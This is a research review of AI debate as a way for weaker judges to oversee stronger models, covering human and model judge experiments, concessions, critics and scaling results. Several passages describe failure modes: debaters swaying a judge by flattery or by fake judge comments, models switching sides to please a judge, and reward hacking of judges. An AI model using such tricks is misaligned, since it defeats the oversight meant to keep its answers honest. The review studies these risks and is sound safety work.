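Choosing the best of four candidate arguments (best-of-4) made no substantial difference to judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, because best-of-N is supposed to approximate it. But they chose from fewer candidates than Khan and colleagues, who used best-of-16 and best-of-32, and the debater model made the choice even when a different model was the judge. Khan and colleagues had found that selection helped less when the selecting model and the judge were different. The null result is therefore better evidence about this selection method than about training.

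### Earlier attempts without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried other datasets before they settled on QuALITY. In one set of experiments, they used GPT-4 as both judge and debaters on ten standard benchmarks. The judge did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions that Kenton and colleagues also used. The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4 alone, because its score was the best from several prompting methods.

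Khan and colleagues thought debate might help more on questions GPT-4 usually got wrong, so they tried GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%. The debaters didn't know enough about those questions to build a persuasive case for either answer. They also tried Claude 2 as a weaker judge of GPT-4 debaters. On MMLU, a broad test of school and college subjects, Claude 2 was no more accurate after reading the arguments than when it answered alone, which Khan and colleagues attributed to its limited ability to weigh arguments.

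These attempts are only weak evidence against debate on such questions, because they took just a few weeks, involved no training and did not test the trend. But Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY after debate had failed elsewhere, so the headline gain they measured there is probably larger than it would be on a typical task.

### Debaters who concede

Another reason to prefer QuALITY is that debaters assigned the wrong answer concede less often on it. On many datasets, a wrong answer is hard to defend without an obvious falsehood. In maths, for example, the debater has to write a proof with a mistake in it. Khan and colleagues found that debaters on such datasets often conceded or pointed out the mistake they had just introduced, and changing the prompts didn't solve this. The long stories in QuALITY make concessions rarer because they usually contain genuine quotes that seem to support the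 most tempting wrong answer.

Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the wrong side concedes in a share $c$ of debates and the judge is right on a share $a$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$c + (1-c)a$$

With $a$ at 60%, concessions in a quarter of debates raise accuracy to 70%. If the wrong side always concedes, even a judge that can't evaluate arguments is always right. Concessions would be little use to a developer with hard questions, because a debater that can't identify the right answer can't determine when to concede. Training debaters to win would also discourage them from conceding, which would remove the extra accuracy.

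Consultants concede too, so concessions distort the comparison between debate and consultancy less than the comparison between debate and the judge answering alone. Small changes in wording can affect how often consultants concede. When Khan and colleagues reworded part of the consultant's prompt, it conceded on another 3% of the questions.

Concessions could affect the trend in either direction. If debaters differed only in how readily they concede, the more persuasive ones would have less accurate judges. But a more capable model may both argue better and recognize more often that its assigned answer is wrong. Its judge would then be more accurate partly because of honesty training. Experimenters would need to count each debater's concessions to separate these effects.

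Khan and colleagues suggest using models without honesty training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead required each debater to keep to a general position. For example, a debater who denied a fact about supersonic airliners also had to maintain that such aircraft never existed. This rule was meant to stop both debaters from drifting towards the same answer in different words.

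### When a critic is useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a proposer and a critic without assigning them sides. The judge sees the task and the proposer's solution, so the critic has no hidden information to reveal. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. The F1 score for right solutions combines precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right, with recall, the share of right solutions that the judge accepts:

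$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers averaged the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions to get macro-F1. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 43%.

The researchers compared debate with open consultancy:

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
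|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

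With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points because consultancy improved. The researchers consider this figure more reliable. On the code problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the gain there doesn't come only from running more models.

A wider gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairs benefit. The judge in the last pair trails its debater by 13 points and gains nothing, while the judge in the first pair trails by less than nine points and gains a lot.

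One proposal is that the critic helps the judge only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions by less than one point or not at all. In the other three pairs, the judge's score after debate was within three points of the critic's own. In all five pairs, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough to produce a gain.

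The researchers looked through the correct verdicts for signs that the judge had checked the critic's claims itself. In the three pairs that gained, the judge did its own checking in 91% to 100% of correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's share fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to treat its opinion as evidence.

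These results don't show that both conditions are necessary, because both failed in the same two pairs. A judge that copied a better critic would also improve. If a judge replaces its own checking with the opinion of an equally good critic, its score should stay about the same, which is what happened with gpt-oss. Pairing a judge that seldom checks with a clearly better critic would test the second condition separately. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule, and the researchers note that the three pairs that improved were the most capable.

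Checking a critic's claims should matter more once the critic has been trained to win. The critics in this experiment had no such training and could agree with a good solution, so their opinions were informative. In the reinforcement learning runs by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to condemn every solution, so its opinion carried no information and a judge that copied it would reject everything. Training could therefore remove the critic's advantage even while making the critic more persuasive.

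The researchers didn't vary how persuasive the critics were, so the experiment measures how accurate the judges were but not how persuasiveness affects accuracy. When they varied the length of the debate, they found that the critic's opening statement produced the whole gain. In the pairs that benefited, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from three rounds over one, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge during training.

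### Widening the gap between debater and judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the models it oversees. It used 20 questions each from QuALITY, BoolQ, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA (formal logic problems). In its version of debate, one model argues both sides to a judge. The judge wins if it chooses the right answer; otherwise the debating model wins. Each model therefore gets one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater.

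Models with higher Chatbot Arena scores, used as a measure of general ability, were better judges on three of the four datasets, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. On BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. But the flat result doesn't reproduce the upward trend. A debater's rating here measures how often the judge is wrong, so if stronger debaters made judges more accurate, their ratings would fall. A flat line means that greater ability helped the right and wrong sides about equally. The test is indirect, since general ability is not the same as persuasiveness. With 20 questions per dataset, a single verdict also changes accuracy by five percentage points, so a gain as small as the four points in Arnesen and colleagues' training experiment would be hard to detect.

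If these lines are right, weakening the judge lowers its accuracy, but strengthening the debaters does not change it, even though both widen the gap between debaters and judge.

The paper's best-known figure is a 51.7% success rate for debate when the overseen model is 400 points ahead. It assumes that developers can use a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model. The three other games in the study had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%, but these aren't directly comparable, because a judge that guesses is right half the time in debate, whereas a player that acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The models also spanned only 274 points, so the 51.7% figure is an extrapolation. It therefore gives little reason to think that debate works when the gap is wide.

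Other experiments also suggest that the judge's ability matters a great deal. Khan and colleagues calculated how much of the difference between a judge with no help and one that could read the story debate made up:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with debate} - \text{accuracy alone}}{\text{accuracy with the story} - \text{accuracy alone}}$$

For GPT-4-Turbo the answer was about 60%. Debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo there was no clear benefit.

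Models can learn some of the ability to judge debates. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct answers to 569 debates between people, it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it a worse judge. A few example debates in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points, but Kenton and colleagues found that examples did not consistently help their judges.

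Persuasiveness can also affect a judge only if the judge notices good arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares strong and weak persuaders on claims about Covid-19 and the climate. Consultants that argued confidently for a false claim sharply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. Weak consultants swayed the smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, as much as strong ones did. Both judges were steadier in debate, though speaker order still affected GPT-4o. If a weak judge's accuracy doesn't change as debaters become more persuasive, the reason may be only that it can't tell the debaters apart. Khan and colleagues' weaker judges also struggled to do this.

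Two judges of similar ability can respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, with no text hidden from the judges. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8% of the time before reading the debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be chance (p = 0.068). Both judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could mislead them on many more questions than it could correct. The debating model was the same throughout, so this experiment too measures only the level of accuracy, not the effect of training debaters to persuade.

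### Questions with no correct answer

Judge accuracy has no meaning on questions without a correct answer, but researchers can still test whether a model argues better for what it says it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

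All four models earned higher Elo ratings when they defended their own stated views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge may simply have shared the models' views, though. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. If language models tend to agree with each other on moral questions, each will win more often when defending its own view, even if it argues both sides equally well. Looking only at questions where the judge and the debater disagreed would help show whether debaters argue better for their own views.

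Another result makes it doubtful that the models argued badly against their own views. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for each side. It rated the ones against the model's stated view as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them.

The researchers also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge with opposing values. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely did so without a description. Training debaters who choose their own answers could strengthen this tendency, since agreeing with the judge is an easy way to win. On questions with a correct answer, this would favour the correct answer only when the judge already leaned towards it.

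### The settings compared

The table also includes earlier training results, because none of the comparisons in this section trained its debaters.

| Experiment | Information gap | Judge | How the researchers changed the debaters | What it tests | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, QuALITY | Hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models | Different models, best-of-N, critiques | Trend | Accuracy rises with persuasiveness |
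| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | Preference training | Trend | Accuracy rises by four points |
| Kenton and colleagues, tasks with a text | Hidden text | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Different models, best-of-4 | Trend | Accuracy rises, truth advantage grows slightly |
| Kenton and colleagues, tasks without a text | None | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Different models, best-of-4 | Trend | Little change |
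| Engels and colleagues | Hidden text on some tasks | Models of varying ability | Different models | Trend, indirectly | No clear change with stronger debaters |
| Khan and colleagues, other datasets | None | GPT-4 or Claude 2 | No change | Level | Usually no gain over answering alone, sometimes a loss |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, three pairs | None | Weaker than the debater, checks the critic's claims | No change | Level | Macro-F1 rises by 7 to 16 points |
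| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, two pairs | None | Weaker than the debater, checks less when there is a critic | No change | Level | No significant change |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | None | GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 | No change | Level | A gain for GPT-5.2, a possible loss for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reinforcement learning, with short critiques | Proposer accuracy | Better answers, and a judge that is harder to hack |
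| Carro and colleagues | No correct answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arguing for or against their stated views | Persuasiveness only | Debaters win more often with their own views |

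## Experiments with human judges

In most experiments with human judges, people were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. But nearly all of these experiments used debaters of only one strength, so they provide little evidence on whether people, like the model judges in Khan and colleagues' tournament, become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

### Early debates that did not help

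*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first tests on QuALITY stories. Hired writers read each story and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, adding a few quoted passages. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and could also look at the story. The quoted passages made the judges more accurate, but the writers' arguments did not improve accuracy further.

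In the earlier experiment, the writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so the researchers suspected that judges needed rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added rebuttals, kept the better half of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges answered correctly 75% of the time with only the story and the quoted passages, and 72% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could be due to chance.

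Later experiments with people found benefits from debate, but they compared it with consultancy or with no help. None tested whether the arguments help a judge who already has the quotes, so they don't contradict this null result.

### Competitive debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges couldn't open the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered their score. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. They learned the right answer after each session, so they could improve with practice.

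Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. With so many changes, it is hard to say which mattered most. Hiding the story probably mattered a lot, because these judges nearly always started close to even odds, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could answer most questions without any arguments. The comparison with consultancy is also imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began and the participants changed over time.

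The researchers also had people judge GPT-4:

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| People | 84% | 74% |

Michael and colleagues see this as evidence that more skilled debaters help the judge but more skilled consultants don't. The pattern matches the results with model judges, but the samples are small. Judge accuracy rose six points in debate and fell six in consultancy, and the 12-point difference has a standard error of about eight points. GPT-4 also quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, so its judges had less evidence.

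The fall in accuracy under consultancy came from cases where the consultant defended a wrong answer. GPT-4 fooled judges in 13% of those cases, and human consultants fooled them in 40%. If half the human consultants had the right answer, their overall win rate was about 64%, and GPT-4's was about 44%. With a 64% win rate, judge accuracy could have been as high as 86%, well above the 74% observed, so that limit can't explain the fall. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been bad at lying partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

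Judges got about 24 of the human debates wrong. In 11 of them, the debater with the right answer had failed to make good use of the story's evidence. The researchers expect this problem to shrink as debaters improve, but the opponent would improve too. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round, and a skilled liar could learn to exploit that impatience. The researchers also warn that their debaters may have missed some strong dishonest strategies.

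### People judging language models

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a crowdworking platform. They trained for a week on easier questions, with the answers shown afterwards, and then spent a week on hard questions without feedback. The researchers kept 21 of them. Without using the answer key, they dropped those whose verdicts agreed least with other people's or who explained their verdicts badly.

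In the main trial, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, using best-of-16, served as both debater and consultant. The judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. People with no help were right 60% of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

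The judges were also better calibrated in debate, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. If anything, their confidence was too low. In debates without questions from the judge, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater defending the right answer chose poor quotes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges believed a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14% of the failed consultancies. More suspicion would therefore have prevented few of these errors, because the consultant usually made a plausible case and the judge had no way to find the missing evidence.

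Combining several people's verdicts on a question improved accuracy under both protocols. With six verdicts weighted by confidence, accuracy under debate reached 95% to 98%. Each person read a newly generated transcript, so combining their verdicts averaged out weak arguments as well as errors of judgement.

### Did people do better with more persuasive debaters?

The main trial didn't test this, because every debater in it was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. Khan and colleagues ran a follow-up with two weaker debaters, collecting 519 judgements on a different set of questions. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 was 62 Elo points below the debater in the main trial, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was 201 points below. People were less accurate with each of these debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, which is consistent with the upward trend.

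However, the two weaker debaters had very similar results, even though their ratings were 139 points apart. Those ratings came from model judges, and the researchers conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

Selection within one family of models had no visible effect on human judges' accuracy. Before the main trial, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with GPT-4 models, the first with no selection. Across these and the main trial, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions, prompts and argument lengths also changed, which could hide a small trend. Still, the evidence for an upward trend with human judges comes from comparing different models, and a more capable model may be better at finding the right passage.

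The follow-up provides less evidence about consultants. Khan and colleagues report that the gap in judge accuracy between right and wrong consultants was smaller when the consultants were weaker. If $w$ is the consultant's win rate, this gap equals $2w - 1$. The smaller gap therefore confirms that weaker consultants were less persuasive, but not that people judged them more accurately overall.

### Judges who already have an opinion

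Judges have no prior opinion about an unfamiliar short story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people who did have opinions, about Covid-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. They assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o arguing from reference sources:

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
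|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper highlights that mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Among sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

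The paper's figures also show that people ended up agreeing with a lone consultant in about 84% of cases where it was right and 63% of cases where it was wrong. Among judges who started with the right answer and were challenged by a wrong consultant, mainstream judges gave up their answer 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39% of the time.

Judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, but their confidence was still not very useful. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

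### The same debates judged by people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used people as well as models to judge its debates about little-known technologies. The human experiments had 507 participants, who each saw only one debate or consultancy. About half began with a false general belief, for example that it is impossible to capture an image of a black hole.

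In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who faced a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

An accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. But people in two other conditions also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure but more reliable, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

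Most of the models had less room to improve. Without instructions about what to believe, the five proprietary models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The three small open-weight models all became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, the paper's clearest evidence that debate can harm a weak model judge.

To compare models with people more closely, the researchers also told models to hold a true or false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, both close to the human gain. The other three proprietary models hardly changed. Given these mixed results, the paper's title is too sweeping.

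A belief assigned in a prompt is also a poor substitute for a real one. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have found the debate unconvincing, or may just have been following the first instruction.

### What model judges can and cannot predict

Results with model judges can understate how well debate would work with human judges. On the same 47 questions, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo. Debate also does little to improve a model judge's accuracy when the model already knows the answers.

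Judges' accuracy after debate can be higher when models stand in for people. In the Covid-19 study, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people, so they would have been too optimistic a guide to human performance.

The trend could also differ for human judges, because debaters learn to persuade whichever judge rewards them. Training against a model may teach them tricks that people would ignore, such as writing comments that appear to come from the judge. Training against people could reward flattering their existing opinions or wearing down their patience. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to select the debaters' arguments, so even the strongest debaters were not optimized to persuade people. The high accuracy of human judges in that trial therefore doesn't show how accurately people would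 judge debaters that were.

The direct test would be to train debaters on human verdicts and track people's accuracy during training. Radhakrishnan, Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and the DeepMind researchers all trained their debaters against model judges instead. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, because their judge had learned to imitate human verdicts. But such a judge can have different weaknesses from the people it imitates. When Wen and colleagues trained a single model partly against judges that imitated people, real people became worse at evaluating its answers.

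Cost is one obstacle to training debaters with human judges. Arnesen and colleagues' two rounds of training needed verdicts on about 20,000 debates, roughly three times as many judgements as Khan and colleagues collected from people in their whole project. At that project's pace and pay, getting those verdicts from people would take about 3,000 hours and cost more than $100,000. A long reinforcement learning run would need many more verdicts.

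A cheaper experiment would train debaters with a model as the judge, then ask people to judge debates by copies of the debaters saved at different points in training. Having an 80% chance of detecting a rise in people's accuracy from 77% to 81% would take about 1,600 independent judgements for each copy. This would show whether the skill debaters learn with a model judge also helps people find the right answer, but not what debaters would learn if people rewarded them.
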